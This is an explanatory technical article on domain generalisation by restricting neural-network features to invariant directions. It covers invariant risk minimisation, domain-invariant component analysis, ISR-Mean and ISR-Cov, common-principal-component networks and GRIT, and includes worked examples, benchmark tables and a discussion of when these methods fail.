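# Restricting a network's features to invariant directions for domain generalisation, and when it fails

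## What does it mean to restrict a network to invariant directions?

Domain generalisation is the task of training a model on data from several sources so that it also predicts well on a source not used in training. Each source, such as one hospital, one camera or one style of picture, is called a *domain* (many papers write *environment*). Formally, a domain is a joint probability distribution over inputs x and labels y, so two domains can differ in their inputs, in how the inputs relate to the labels, or in both. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the task with a benchmark in which the training domains are sketches, cartoons and art paintings, and the test domain is photographs. The developer has no photographs before the test, not even unlabelled ones, whereas in domain adaptation some data from the target domain is available. *Domain Generalization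 via Invariant Feature Representation* (Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf, 2013) gives a medical example of why the harder task is useful. Experts label the blood cells of some patients by type, and a classifier trained on those labels should then work on the next patient without retraining.

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the data from all domains and minimises the average loss. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate the problem with cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can reach a low loss by classifying the landscape, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, describe a real skin-lesion model that associated rulers with malignancy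 because training images with rulers were more often malignant. In-domain accuracy, meaning accuracy on fresh data from the training domains, would not expose the fault, because the rulers appear there too.

Restricting a network to invariant directions is one way to use differences between domains to improve its predictions. It means working out which of the network's features have a stable relation to the label across domains, and letting the prediction depend only on those. Suppose 80% of cows stand on grass in one country's photographs and 90% in another's. The link between grass and the label "cow" is strong but unstable, whereas an animal's shape should relate to the label in the same way in both countries. Comparing the countries can reveal that the link to grass is unstable, but pooling and shuffling the data discards this evidence.

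### Directions and the projector

A typical classifier has a feature extractor φ and a linear head. The feature extractor turns an input x into a vector z = φ(x) of d numbers, the activations of some layer. The linear head uses a weight vector w to compute a score w·z, and the sign of the score gives the predicted label, +1 or −1. (This omits the constant term, which changes nothing below.) The vectors z lie in the *feature space*. A *direction* in that space is a line through the origin, given by a unit vector u, and the component of z along it is u·z. A direction can mix all d activations, so it need not correspond to a single neuron. A *subspace* is the set of all linear combinations of several directions.

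To remove k directions, choose perpendicular unit vectors u₁, …, uₖ that span them and make these the columns of a matrix U. The orthogonal projector is

P = I − UUᵀ, so that Pz = z − (u₁·z)u₁ − … − (uₖ·z)uₖ.

It sets the components of z along the removed directions to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to them as it was.

Training a linear head on projected features is equivalent to training it on the original features with its weights constrained to have no component along the removed directions. Because the projection matrix P is symmetric, w·(Pz) = (Pw)·z, so a head w on the projected features gives the same scores as the head Pw on the original ones, and Pw has no component along any removed direction. Conversely, if a weight vector v has no component along those directions, then Pv = v, so v gives the same scores with or without the projection. The two procedures therefore search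 the same set of prediction rules, and a rule that minimises the training loss in one also minimises it in the other. Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025) state this equivalence for ERM in *GRIT*, a recent method of this kind. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that the linear predictors reachable through a linear map of the features are exactly those perpendicular to the directions the map sends to zero.

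The weights w fitted on projected features are not unique, because adding a multiple of a removed direction to w changes no score. Ordinary weight decay, which penalises the size of w, resolves this by driving the component of w along the removed directions to zero.

The head applied to Pz can also be nonlinear. Its output is the same at z and at z + u for every u in the removed subspace U. But if a retained direction correlates with a removed one, the head can still use some information about the removed direction. The invariance holds for any choice of U, so whether the projection helps with domain generalisation depends on removing the right directions.

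### A worked example with two features

Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the feature space have two coordinates:

- a stable feature, z₁ = y + noise;
- a spurious feature, z₂ = a·y + noise.

The two noise terms are independent Gaussians with variance 1. The number a is 1 in the first training domain, 2 in the second, and −1 in the new domain, where the spurious feature's relationship to the label is reversed. Gaussian models of this form are common in the theory. For example, *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) separates invariant features, whose joint distribution with the label is fixed, from environmental features, whose distribution can vary.

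Pool the two training domains in equal parts and fit a linear classifier by least squares. The averages it needs are E[z₁²] = 2, E[z₂²] = (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5, E[z₁z₂] = (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5, E[z₁y] = 1 and E[z₂y] = 1.5. The weights solve

2w₁ + 1.5w₂ = 1 and 1.5w₁ + 3.5w₂ = 1.5,

which gives w₁ = 5/19 and w₂ = 6/19, a ratio of 1 to 1.2. The spurious feature gets the larger weight, and on the training data it deserves it, being on average the stronger signal.

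Only the ratio of the coefficients affects the sign, so we can take the score to be z₁ + 1.2z₂. For an example with y = +1, the score has mean 1 + 1.2a and standard deviation √(1 + 1.44) ≈ 1.562. The accuracy is the probability that a Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation is positive, which is the standard normal cumulative probability at (1 + 1.2a)/1.562. By symmetry, the accuracy is the same for examples with y = −1.

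Setting u = (0, 1) removes the spurious direction. The projector keeps z₁ and sets z₂ to zero, so the score is z₁ alone. The accuracy is then the normal cumulative probability at 1, which does not depend on a.

| Domain | Mean score ÷ spread, both features | Accuracy, both features | Accuracy, stable feature only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training domain, a = 1 | 2.2 / 1.562 = 1.41 | 92% | 84% |
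| Second training domain, a = 2 | 3.4 / 1.562 = 2.18 | 98.5% | 84% |
| New domain, a = −1 | −0.2 / 1.562 = −0.13 | 45% | 84% |

The pooled classifier is nearly optimal in its training domains. In the new domain it does slightly worse than chance, because the two features almost cancel each other out. The restricted classifier is 84% accurate in every domain, but loses 8 points in one training domain and 14 in the other.

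### Three things that go by the name of invariance

In the example it was obvious which feature to remove. With real features someone has to test for invariance, and papers use that word for at least three different properties of a feature z:

1. Its distribution, p(z), is the same in every domain. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) defines "domain-invariant" this way.
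2. Its distribution given the label, p(z|y), is the same in every domain.
3. The distribution of the label given the feature, p(y|z), is the same in every domain.

For the purpose of prediction, a direction is *invariant* if a given value of the feature implies the same distribution over labels in every domain. A *spurious direction* predicts the label in training, but its relationship to the label changes between domains. A direction is *domain-specific* if its own distribution differs between domains, whether or not its relationship to the label changes.

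The two-feature example can be extended to cases where the three differ. For balanced labels, the log-odds of y = +1 given z₁ are 2z₁ in every domain, and given z₂ they are 2a·z₂. So z₂ = 1 means an 88% chance of a positive label in the first domain, 98% in the second and 12% in the new one. Yet the distribution of z₂ in both the first domain and the new one is an equal mixture of two bell curves centred on +1 and −1. Checking only p(z₂) in those two domains would show no difference, although the relationship between z₂ and the label had reversed.

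| What changes between two domains | p(z) | p(z\|y) | p(y\|z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the stable feature, balanced labels) | same | same | same |
| The spurious feature goes from a = 1 to a = 2 | differs | differs | differs |
| The spurious feature goes from a = 1 to a = −1 | same | differs | differs |
| Positives go from 50% to 90% (the stable feature) | differs | same | differs |
| The mix of inputs changes, the labelling rule does not | differs | differs in general | same |

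The fourth row is a problem for the first definition. Arjovsky and colleagues consider two domains that differ only in their label proportions, with 50% positive in the source and 90% in the target. A classifier trained on the source would still work well on the target, but a method that requires equal p(z) must produce the same share of positive predictions in both. They put the resulting accuracy at no more than 20%, which looks like a slip, since a classifier that calls half the cases positive when 90% are can still be right 60% of the time. Their objection still holds, and is stronger than a limit on accuracy, because when only the label proportions differ, a feature can have equal p(z) in both domains only if it carries no information about the label, so the method would have to discard z₁.

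The second definition handles that case but fails in the fifth row. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) proves that matching p(z|y) yields a classifier that generalises if the stable feature's distribution given the label is constant across domains. Arjovsky and colleagues describe a problem where it is not, with discrete inputs and a fixed, noisy labelling rule, in which only the frequencies of the inputs change. The unaltered input is already a perfectly invariant feature there, but matching p(z|y) almost surely rejects it. Even the third definition is affected by a change in label proportions. When positives go from 50% to 90%, the log-odds given z₁ shift by a constant, ln 9 ≈ 2.2, so the best threshold moves while the direction stays as useful as before.

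Requiring several kinds of invariance at once does not avoid this problem. If p(z) and p(y|z) are both the same in every domain, then so is the overall share of each label, because that share is the average of p(y|z) over p(z). *Domain Invariant Representation Learning with Domain Density Transformations* (2021) finds that a feature with both properties exists if and only if the label proportions match across domains. It is better to choose which distribution to match based on how the data were generated. According to *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022), matching p(z|y) is appropriate when the label causes the features, and matching p(z) is appropriate when the domain and the label are confounded. Either is justified only if it fits the actual causal structure.

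Confusing domain-specific features with spurious ones is the mistake most likely to do damage. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small regression problem. A cause X₁ is Gaussian with variance σ², the target Y is X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and an effect X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. One training domain has σ² = 10 and the other has σ² = 20. The distribution of X₁ differs between them, but the best prediction of Y from X₁ has slope 1 in both, so X₁ is domain-specific but not spurious. When Y is predicted from X₂ alone, the slope is 0.95 in the first domain and 0.98 in the second, and it would fall towards zero in a domain with small σ². A method that deletes every feature whose distribution differs between domains would delete X₁, even though X₁ is the one variable worth keeping because its slope is stable.

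An invariant feature can also be useless for prediction. A feature that is always zero satisfies the first two definitions in any data, and the third whenever the label proportions are the same across domains. Every sensible method therefore requires features to be both stable and predictive.

### Where the idea came from

Projecting out unwanted directions was established practice in speaker recognition before it was used in neural networks. The task is to decide whether two recordings have the same speaker, and the nuisance is anything else that varies between one person's recordings, such as the telephone channel or the language. *Channel compensation for SVM speaker recognition* (Solomonoff, Quillen and Campbell, 2004) addressed this problem, and in 2005 Solomonoff, Campbell and Boardman published the method now known as nuisance attribute projection. It estimates a small nuisance subspace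 from many speakers and removes it before fitting a support vector machine, a type of linear classifier. *Variability Compensated Support Vector Machines Applied to Speaker Verification* (Karam and Campbell, 2009) made the strength of the projection adjustable by adding a penalty (ξ/2)‖UUᵀw‖² to the training objective. The paper showed that this is equivalent to inserting the matrix I − (ξ/(1 + ξ))UUᵀ into the inner product between two feature vectors. Setting ξ = 0 gives ordinary training, and as ξ goes to infinity the matrix approaches the projector P. The best systems in the paper used intermediate values of ξ.

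Muandet and colleagues brought the idea to domain generalisation in 2013. Their method, domain-invariant component analysis, looks for a low-dimensional projection of the inputs, or of a nonlinear transformation of them, that makes the training domains' input distributions as similar as possible while preserving information about the label. It aims for the first kind of invariance above and assumes that the third holds, at least approximately.

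Invariant risk minimisation, from 2019, targets the third kind directly. It looks for a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain and, among such representations, one that predicts well. In the two-feature example, this criterion selects the stable feature. A classifier that uses both features has optimal weights in the ratio 1 to 1 in the first domain and 1 to 2 in the second, so no single classifier is best in both. Combining the features into c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ doesn't help either, because the log-odds then rise with slope 2(c₁ + a·c₂)/(c₁² + c₂²), which depends on a unless c₂ = 0.

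A shared optimal classifier and a shared p(y|z) are not quite the same condition when the head has to be linear. Bai and colleagues give an example where Y = Z³ in every domain and Z takes the values ±1 and ±2. The best-fitting straight line has slope 1.9 if a tenth of the examples have Z = ±2 and 3.4 if half do, so with a linear head the criterion would reject a feature that determines the label exactly.

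## How are the directions found by comparing domains?

Invariant risk minimisation uses gradient descent to find a stable representation, while another family of methods computes the directions explicitly. These methods need to know which domain each training example came from, and most also use the class labels already needed for training. They summarise the features separately in each domain, for example by a mean or a covariance matrix, and look for directions along which the summaries agree. The choice of summary, and whether it is computed within each class, determines which spurious directions a method can detect and which useful ones it discards by mistake.

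### Domain-invariant component analysis

Muandet and colleagues compare the domains' whole input distributions. They use a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are and equals the inner product of two vectors ψ(x) and ψ(x′) in a space with very many dimensions. Averaging ψ(x) over domain i gives a single vector μᵢ that represents the domain. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian one, two domains have the same vector only if they have the same input distribution. The *distributional variance* of N domains is

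(1/N) Σᵢ ‖μᵢ − μ̄‖²,

where μ̄ is the average of the μᵢ. It is an ordinary variance in which every data point is a whole domain, and it equals zero only when all the input distributions coincide.

A projection that discards everything would also make it zero, so the objective has to reward information about the label too. Let n be the number of training examples, K the n × n matrix of kernel values between inputs, and L the corresponding matrix for labels. Each of the m columns of a matrix B defines one retained direction, as a weighted combination of the training examples' ψ vectors. Domain-invariant component analysis chooses B to maximise the ratio of

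(1/n) tr(Bᵀ L(L + nεI)⁻¹ K² B) to tr(Bᵀ K Q K B + Bᵀ K B).

The numerator measures how far the inputs move, on average, along the retained directions as the label changes, and ε is a smoothing constant. The first term in the denominator is the distributional variance of the projected data, where Q contains constants that depend only on the number and sizes of the domains. The second term is the squared length of the directions, which penalises complicated projections. Setting the derivative to zero gives a generalised eigenvalue problem, whose m leading eigenvectors are the columns of B. For tasks without labels, such as image denoising, Muandet and colleagues replace the numerator with the total variance of the projected data.

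The method therefore trades stability against information about the label. A direction can score well because it barely changes between domains, or because it predicts the label so strongly that the ratio stays high even though the direction changes. The method doesn't force the distributional variance to zero, so it can keep a shortcut that predicts the label strongly enough. Muandet and colleagues justify the denominator with a bound on the expected error in a new domain, which tightens as the denominator shrinks. The bound assumes that domains are random draws from one distribution over domains, so it gives little assurance about a new hospital unlike all the earlier ones.

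The denominator also does not use the class labels. In the previous section's two-feature example, both features have mean zero in every domain when the labels are balanced, so a linear kernel, which compares only means, would detect no difference. A Gaussian kernel would detect the change in z₂'s variance, which is 2 in the first training domain and 5 in the second. But like any test of p(z), it would not detect a reversal from a = 1 to a = −1 if applied to z₂ alone, and it would penalise the stable feature whenever the label proportions differed between domains.

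### Subtracting covariances

Comparing domains within a single class avoids the problem with label proportions. The methods that do this use the Gaussian model from *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, or a variant of it. The label is +1 with probability η and −1 otherwise. Given the label y, the d_c invariant features z_c are Gaussian with mean yμ_c and variance σ_c² in every domain. The d_s spurious features z_e are Gaussian with mean yμ_e and variance σ_e², and both of these numbers depend on the domain e. The learner sees only a mixture,

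x = Az_c + Bz_e,

where the fixed matrices A and B together form an invertible square matrix. (This B has nothing to do with the B of the previous method.) Since the mixing can be arbitrary, no single coordinate of x need be invariant.

Within the positive class, the covariance of x in domain e is

Σ_e = σ_c² AAᵀ + σ_e² BBᵀ.

The first term is the same everywhere, so it cancels when one domain's covariance is subtracted from another's:

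Σ₁ − Σ₂ = (σ₁² − σ₂²) BBᵀ.

The eigenvectors of this difference with non-zero eigenvalues span the directions in which the spurious features change x. Projecting them out leaves d_c directions on which z_e has no effect. Two domains are enough for any number of spurious features, as long as the spurious noise level differs between them.

The retained directions can differ from those along which z_c moves x. Suppose x = (z_c + z_e, z_e). The invariant feature z_c moves x along (1, 0), and the spurious feature z_e moves it along (1, 1). The projection keeps the direction perpendicular to (1, 1), which is (1, −1). The component of x along (1, −1) is proportional to x₁ − x₂ = z_c, so the projection recovers the invariant feature even though x₁ mixes it with z_e and x₂ contains only z_e.

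The subtraction has to happen within a class. In the two-feature example, the covariance matrices over both classes are [[2, 1], [1, 2]] in the first training domain and [[2, 2], [2, 5]] in the second. Their difference has eigenvalues of about 0.30 and −3.30. Although z₁ is stable, neither eigenvalue is zero, because the label makes the two features correlate by an amount that depends on a. Within one class, both covariance matrices are the identity, so their difference is zero. The within-class mean of z₂ changes between these domains but its within-class variance does not, so covariance subtraction cannot detect the change. If the noise in z₂ had variance 4 in the second domain, the within-class difference would be [[0, 0], [0, −3]], which would clearly show that z₂ is the spurious direction.

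Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) put an algorithm of this kind in an appendix to *Iterative Feature Matching*. They noted that it needs only a constant number of domains, but called it "extremely brittle" and too dependent on the data model. That criticism seems fair, because the algorithm identifies invariant directions by their zero eigenvalues, and in a finite sample from a real network no eigenvalue is exactly zero.

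Chen and colleagues preferred an algorithm that works in rounds. Each round takes a small group of domains and finds the largest projection under which the class-conditional second moments, E[xxᵀ | y], agree across the group. The next round starts from the projected features and uses a fresh group of domains, which helps remove features that matched by chance. Suppose that, between two domains, the variance of one spurious feature rises by 1 and the variance of another, uncorrelated with it, falls by 1. The variance of their sum stays the same, so matching would accept the sum as invariant. Another pair of domains is unlikely to repeat the cancellation. Each round shrinks the feature space by a constant factor, and they prove that, with high probability, the number of domains required grows only with the logarithm of d_s.

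### Invariant-feature Subspace Recovery

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, turned the comparison of classes across domains into two practical algorithms. ISR-Cov is covariance subtraction:

1. Estimate the covariance of the positive-class features in each domain.
2. Pick two domains whose covariances differ, and subtract one from the other.
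3. Find the eigenvectors of the difference and keep the d_c whose eigenvalues are smallest in absolute value.
4. Train a linear classifier by ERM on the components of the features along those d_c directions.

The absolute value matters because the non-zero eigenvalues are negative when the second domain is noisier. When two domains have similar noise levels, sampling error can obscure the difference, so a more robust version repeats the first three steps for many pairs of domains and averages the resulting subspaces.

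ISR-Mean uses means instead. The mean of the positive class in domain e is Aμ_c + Bμ_e, and only the second term depends on the domain.

1. Compute the mean of the positive-class features in each of the E domains, and stack these means as the rows of a matrix.
2. Apply principal component analysis to the rows: subtract their average, then find the directions along which they vary most, next most, and so on.
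3. Keep the d_c directions along which the means vary least. Under the model, they do not vary along these at all.
4. Train a linear classifier on the components along those directions, as before.

The means of E domains, once centred, span at most E − 1 dimensions, so ISR-Mean needs at least d_s + 1 domains to find all the spurious directions. The spurious means must also be in general position, so that together they cover every spurious direction. ISR-Cov needs two domains. Wang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data per domain, each algorithm recovers the best classifier that uses only invariant features. Invariant risk minimisation also needs d_s + 1 domains in this model, but its objective is non-convex, so training can end in a poor local solution. The ISR algorithms need only an eigendecomposition and a convex fit, but the user must supply d_c, which nobody knows for a real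 network.

In synthetic tests with five invariant and five spurious features, ISR-Mean matched a classifier restricted to the true invariant features once it had six domains, as the theorem predicts. ISR-Cov matched it with two domains, on tasks where the noise level varied between domains. One of the standard tasks has the same noise level in every domain, so Wang and colleagues had to alter it to create a difference that ISR-Cov could detect.

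*Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to more than two classes. With E domains, each class contributes up to E − 1 directions of variation, so k classes can expose up to k(E − 1) spurious directions. For d_s spurious dimensions, ⌈d_s/k⌉ + 1 domains are therefore enough. With 100 spurious dimensions and ten classes, 11 domains are enough instead of 101. This reduction depends on the classes varying in different directions. In the two-class model above, the spurious mean of the negative class is the positive one with its sign reversed, so the second class adds no new direction.

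Their version for regression has no classes to condition on, so it compares the overall feature means of the domains. It makes the strong assumption that the invariant features have the same distribution in every domain. The regression problem by Arjovsky and colleagues in the previous section violates this assumption, since the variance of the cause X₁ is 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. All the means are zero in that problem, so comparing them would not identify any direction to remove. Subtracting the covariances of (X₁, X₂) gives [[10, 10], [10, 20]], which has no zero eigenvalue, so no direction, including X₁, would be classed as invariant.

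### When the stable feature also varies

ISR-Mean finds the invariant feature exactly in the original two-feature example. The positive-class mean is (1, 1) in the first training domain and (1, 2) in the second. Their average is (1, 1.5) and the deviations from it are (0, −0.5) and (0, 0.5), so all the variation is along z₂. The two training domains are just enough for the theorem, since there is one spurious dimension. The method keeps z₁ and gets 84% accuracy in every domain, as calculated in the previous section.

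The strength of the stable feature can also vary between domains. An animal's shape, for example, might be clear in photographs but faint in sketches. Suppose that in the second training domain z₁ = b·y + noise, where the noise has variance b. The log-odds of a positive label given z₁ are then 2b·z₁/b = 2z₁, as in the first domain. Since p(y|z₁) has not changed, z₁ is still an invariant direction in the sense that matters for prediction.

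The positive-class means are now (1, 1) and (b, 2). They differ along (b − 1, 1), so ISR-Mean removes that direction and keeps the perpendicular one. The resulting score is z₁ − (b − 1)z₂. The score's mean for positive examples is 2 − b in both training domains, so the signal shrinks as b rises from 1 and disappears at b = 2. The table shows the resulting accuracy. In both new domains, z₁ has its original strength of 1.

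| Strength b of the stable feature in the second training domain | Score after ISR-Mean | First training domain | Second training domain | New domain, a = −1 | New domain, a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z₁ | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 1.5 | z₁ − 0.5z₂ | 67% | 65% | 91% | 33% |
| 2 | z₁ − z₂ | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A classifier using z₁ alone would have been 89% accurate in the second training domain at b = 1.5, and 92% at b = 2. The projection removes most or all of this predictive signal. At b = 1.5 it also fails to remove the shortcut, because the score includes z₂ with a negative weight. This weight happens to help when the spurious correlation reverses, but it severely reduces accuracy when the correlation becomes stronger than in training.

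ISR-Cov does worse still. At b = 1.5, the within-class covariance changes from [[1, 0], [0, 1]] to [[1.5, 0], [0, 1]]. Only the variance along z₁ changes, so the algorithm deletes the stable feature and keeps the spurious one. The resulting classifier is 84% and 98% accurate in the training domains and 16% accurate in the new domain with a = −1.

Both algorithms fail because they test whether p(z|y) is constant, and in this example p(y|z₁) is constant while p(z₁|y) is not. The eigenvalues do not show this error, because two means always lie on a line, so with two domains ISR-Mean finds a direction of zero variation in any two-dimensional data. A third domain could reveal the problem, since no direction has zero variation if the three means are not on a line, but an algorithm set to keep one direction would still keep the least variable one.

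### Results on the features of trained networks

The linear model does not describe raw images or text, so Wang and colleagues applied ISR to the hidden-layer features of networks that they had already trained. They replaced only the final linear layer. They used three datasets in which a nuisance attribute correlates with the label, and treated each value of the attribute as a domain:

- Waterbirds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds and the domains are water and land backgrounds. Of 4,795 training images, 56 show waterbirds on land.
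- CelebA, where the task is to classify celebrities' hair as blond or dark and the domains are male and female.
- MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts, follows from or is neutral towards another. The domains are sentence pairs with and without negation words, which are more common in contradictions.

The main measure is worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any combination of label and attribute. The table gives it for networks trained by ERM, with average accuracy in brackets. The last column gives worst-group accuracy without any projection for networks trained by group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO), which minimises the loss on the worst group.

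| Dataset | ERM | ERM + ISR-Mean | ERM + ISR-Cov | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.9% (86.7%) | 76.1% (87.9%) | 82.5% (90.5%) | 90.8% |
| CelebA | 46.4% (95.1%) | 55.4% (94.3%) | 79.7% (90.1%) | 88.2% |
| MultiNLI | 66.0% (82.5%) | 72.6% (82.1%) | 74.2% (81.3%) | 78.4% |

These gains are large for a change to one layer, particularly the 33 points from ISR-Cov on CelebA, though average accuracy fell by 5 points there. However, on all three datasets, networks trained with GroupDRO had much higher worst-group accuracy before ISR was applied than the ERM networks had after it. Adding ISR to the GroupDRO networks raised worst-group accuracy by 2 to 3 points on CelebA and changed it by less than 1 point on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, with ISR-Mean lowering it slightly on Waterbirds. The projection seems to help most when the training method does nothing to reduce the network's reliance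 on the shortcut.

ISR can work with fewer domain labels. When Wang and colleagues kept the background labels for only a tenth of the Waterbirds training images, ISR-Mean still reached 73.4% worst-group accuracy on ERM features. With half of the labels, ISR-Cov reached 80.9%. But they had also stopped training each network when its worst-group accuracy on validation data was highest, which requires group labels for the validation data.

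The ranking of the two algorithms depends on the features. Wang and colleagues also tried features from CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions. An ordinary linear classifier on these features had a worst-group accuracy of 53.0% on Waterbirds. ISR-Mean raised this to 71.8% and ISR-Cov only to 55.8%, whereas ISR-Cov did better than ISR-Mean on features from the ERM-trained network.

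There are reasons to be cautious about treating these results as support for the theory. Each dataset has only two domains, so the guarantee for ISR-Mean would apply only if the spurious features occupied a single dimension. None of the test sets contains a new domain. In Waterbirds, for instance, both backgrounds appear in the training data, and the test measures whether the classifier still works when birds and backgrounds are no longer correlated. A background label is also more specific than an ordinary domain label, because it identifies the attribute that the classifier should ignore.

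### Common principal components in deep networks

A more recent line of work looks for axes that the domains share instead of directions in which they differ. It adapts common principal component analysis, a statistical method from 1984. The method assumes that the covariance matrices of K groups have the form

S_k = βΛ_kβᵀ, for k = 1, …, K,

where β is an orthogonal matrix common to all groups and each Λ_k is a diagonal matrix specific to one group. So the groups share their principal axes, but the variance along each axis can differ from group to group.

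*Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (Chen and Seghouane, 2026) builds this into an image classifier, released in May 2026 as CPCANet and renamed CPCNet in a November revision. The network compresses its features f, which have 2,048 dimensions in a standard ResNet-50, to 256 dimensions. It estimates the covariance S_k of the compressed features in each domain k, and three layers that imitate the steps of the classical algorithm compute a common basis β. A penalty on the off-diagonal entries of βᵀS_kβ encourages the network to learn features for which such a basis exists.

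CPCNet then rescales and shifts the original features instead of deleting directions, which is a much looser restriction than a projection. Two small networks take the compressed features, expressed in the common basis, and output a scaling factor γ between 0 and 2 and a shift Δf for every original feature. The classifier receives f ⊙ γ + Δf, where ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. At the start of training γ is 1 and Δf is 0, so the model begins as ordinary ERM.

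It is also unclear why shared axes should have a stable relation to the label. In the two-feature example, when the classes are pooled, the principal axes are (1, 1) and (1, −1) in the first training domain and (1, 2) and (2, −1) in the second, so the domains have no common basis. Within a class, the covariance is the identity in both domains, so every basis is common. Neither calculation shows that z₂ is spurious. A deep network can change its features until their axes line up across domains, but whether this makes the features more invariant has to be tested empirically.

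CPCNet also has a practical problem, because it estimates covariances from each mini-batch, the small sample of data used in one training step, which has only 32 images per domain. A covariance matrix estimated from 32 centred examples has rank at most 31. In a 256-dimensional space, the examples therefore have no variance in at least 225 dimensions and give no information about where the axes lie there.

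Chen and Seghouane (2026), in *Projection Pursuit CPCANet for Domain Generalization*, published a successor in July that avoids estimating covariances. It treats β as a parameter of the network and learns it over the whole of training, so that information accumulates across batches. To keep β orthogonal, it computes

β = (I − A/2)(I + A/2)⁻¹

from a matrix A with Aᵀ = −A, which always yields an orthogonal matrix. The training objective rewards a large spread of the projected features within each domain, measured as the average absolute distance from the median. Rotating the axes leaves the total variance unchanged, so an unweighted sum of variances could not favour one basis over another. The objective therefore gives the first axis the most weight and each later axis less, which pushes the spread into the leading axes. It rewards variance without asking whether the variance has anything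 to do with the label, and whether variance is any guide to spuriousness is a separate question.

Chen and Seghouane tested both versions on four standard image benchmarks, training on all but one domain and testing on the one left out. These are the accuracies with a ResNet-50:

| Benchmark | ERM | CPCNet | Projection-pursuit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (art, cartoons, photographs, sketches) | 84.1% | 85.5% | 85.1% |
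| VLCS (four photograph collections) | 74.5% | 75.9% | 75.3% |
| OfficeHome (art, clip art, product images, photographs) | 67.1% | 69.3% | 69.1% |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras in four places) | 49.0% | 47.4% | 47.5% |
| Average | 68.7% | 69.5% | 69.2% |

CPCNet gains 0.8 points over ERM on average and its successor gains 0.5, but both lose about 1.5 points on TerraIncognita. Chen and Seghouane call the improvements over existing methods "relatively modest" in some settings. The gains depend on which ERM results are used as the baseline. Their July paper also lists ERM results from DomainBed, the test suite whose protocol they follow. In those results, ERM scores 85.5% on PACS, level with CPCNet, and 77.5% on VLCS, 1.6 points above CPCNet. ERM lacks both the common basis and the scaling and shifting networks, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the shared axes from that of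 the extra layers.

The highest average they report is 77.2%, for the projection-pursuit version on VMamba-B, a larger and newer network. They give no ERM result for that network, so the figure is weak evidence that the method helps. Fixing the rank problem did not consistently help either. Across the six networks they tried, the projection-pursuit version had a slightly lower average than CPCNet on four and a higher one on two. The largest difference was 0.6 points in its favour, on VMamba-B.

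## How are the directions found from matched pairs or labelled attributes?

Methods that compare whole domains can misclassify a stable feature as spurious if its strength varies between domains. Comparing individual examples with the same content avoids this. If two pictures show the same bird, once over water and once over land, any difference between their features should not affect the prediction. Such matched pairs can come from edited images, several photographs of one object, or repeated measurements of one patient. If pairs are unavailable, a label for the nuisance itself, such as "water background", is usually easier to obtain, but it identifies the directions to remove less reliably.

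### Differences within pairs

GRIT (Bai et al., 2025, revised 2026) estimates the directions from matched pairs, using the features φ(x) of a frozen pretrained network.

1. For each of k pairs, compute the difference δⱼ = φ(xⱼ) − φ(xⱼ′).
2. Form the pair covariance, (1/k) Σⱼ δⱼδⱼᵀ.
3. Take the r eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and project them out of all the features.
4. Fit a classifier to the projected features, using validation data to choose r.

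Unlike an ordinary covariance calculation, step 2 doesn't subtract the average difference. If every difference is taken as land minus water, the average is a background direction, and subtracting it would hide a direction the method is meant to find.

In the two-feature example, two images that show the same animal equally clearly against different backgrounds differ by a vector of the form (0, t), however strong z₁ is in that domain. GRIT would therefore correctly remove z₂, where ISR-Mean and ISR-Cov failed. Pairing a photograph with a sketch would be riskier, because the animal's shape may be fainter in the sketch, and the difference would then also have a component along z₁.

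The theory assumes that the feature space splits into a stable subspace S and a perpendicular unstable subspace U. The stable features must have the same p(y|z) in every domain, which is the third sense of invariance from the first section, so GRIT can keep a domain-specific feature that predicts reliably.

Individual pairs can be imperfect. The leading eigenvectors span U exactly if the pair covariance does not mix U with S and the pairs differ more along every direction in U than along any direction in S. For example, with one stable and one spurious feature, GRIT removes the spurious feature if the pair covariance is diag(0.5, 4), even though the pairs also differ slightly in the stable one, but it would remove the stable feature if the covariance were diag(5, 4).

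### What the risk bound depends on

Bai and colleagues model each difference as a clean part that lies in U, plus independent noise with variance σ² in every direction. Let r* be the dimension of U, and let g be the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the clean parts' covariance. So g measures how strongly the pairs vary the unstable direction that they vary least. If r is at least r*, then with probability at least 1 − η the classifier's logistic loss in a new domain is no more than the sum of four terms:

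- the training loss of the best linear classifier w* that uses only stable directions;
- the change in loss that results when the distribution of the stable features shifts;
- L‖Ew*‖, where E projects onto the r − r* extra directions removed and L measures the size of the features;
- C[(√s + s)√(h/k) + s·h/k], where s = σ²/g, h = d + ln(1/η), and d is the number of features.

Better pairs cannot reduce the first two terms. The third comes from removing too many directions. It is zero when r = r* or when the stable classifier w* does not use the extra directions. The fourth comes from estimating U imperfectly, which discards some useful information and leaves some of the shortcut in place. The factor C grows with the size of the shift along U and with the size of the classifier's weights.

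When pairs are plentiful, the fourth term shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, so halving it takes four times as many pairs. But it also depends on s, the ratio of the noise to the weakest signal, so thousands of pairs that vary the background strongly and the lighting barely at all would still give a poor estimate of the lighting direction. Bai and colleagues construct cases in which the excess loss has this dependence on k and s, so no proof could improve it in general. The guarantee assumes that the classifier minimises the true training loss, so it leaves out the error that comes from training on a finite labelled sample.

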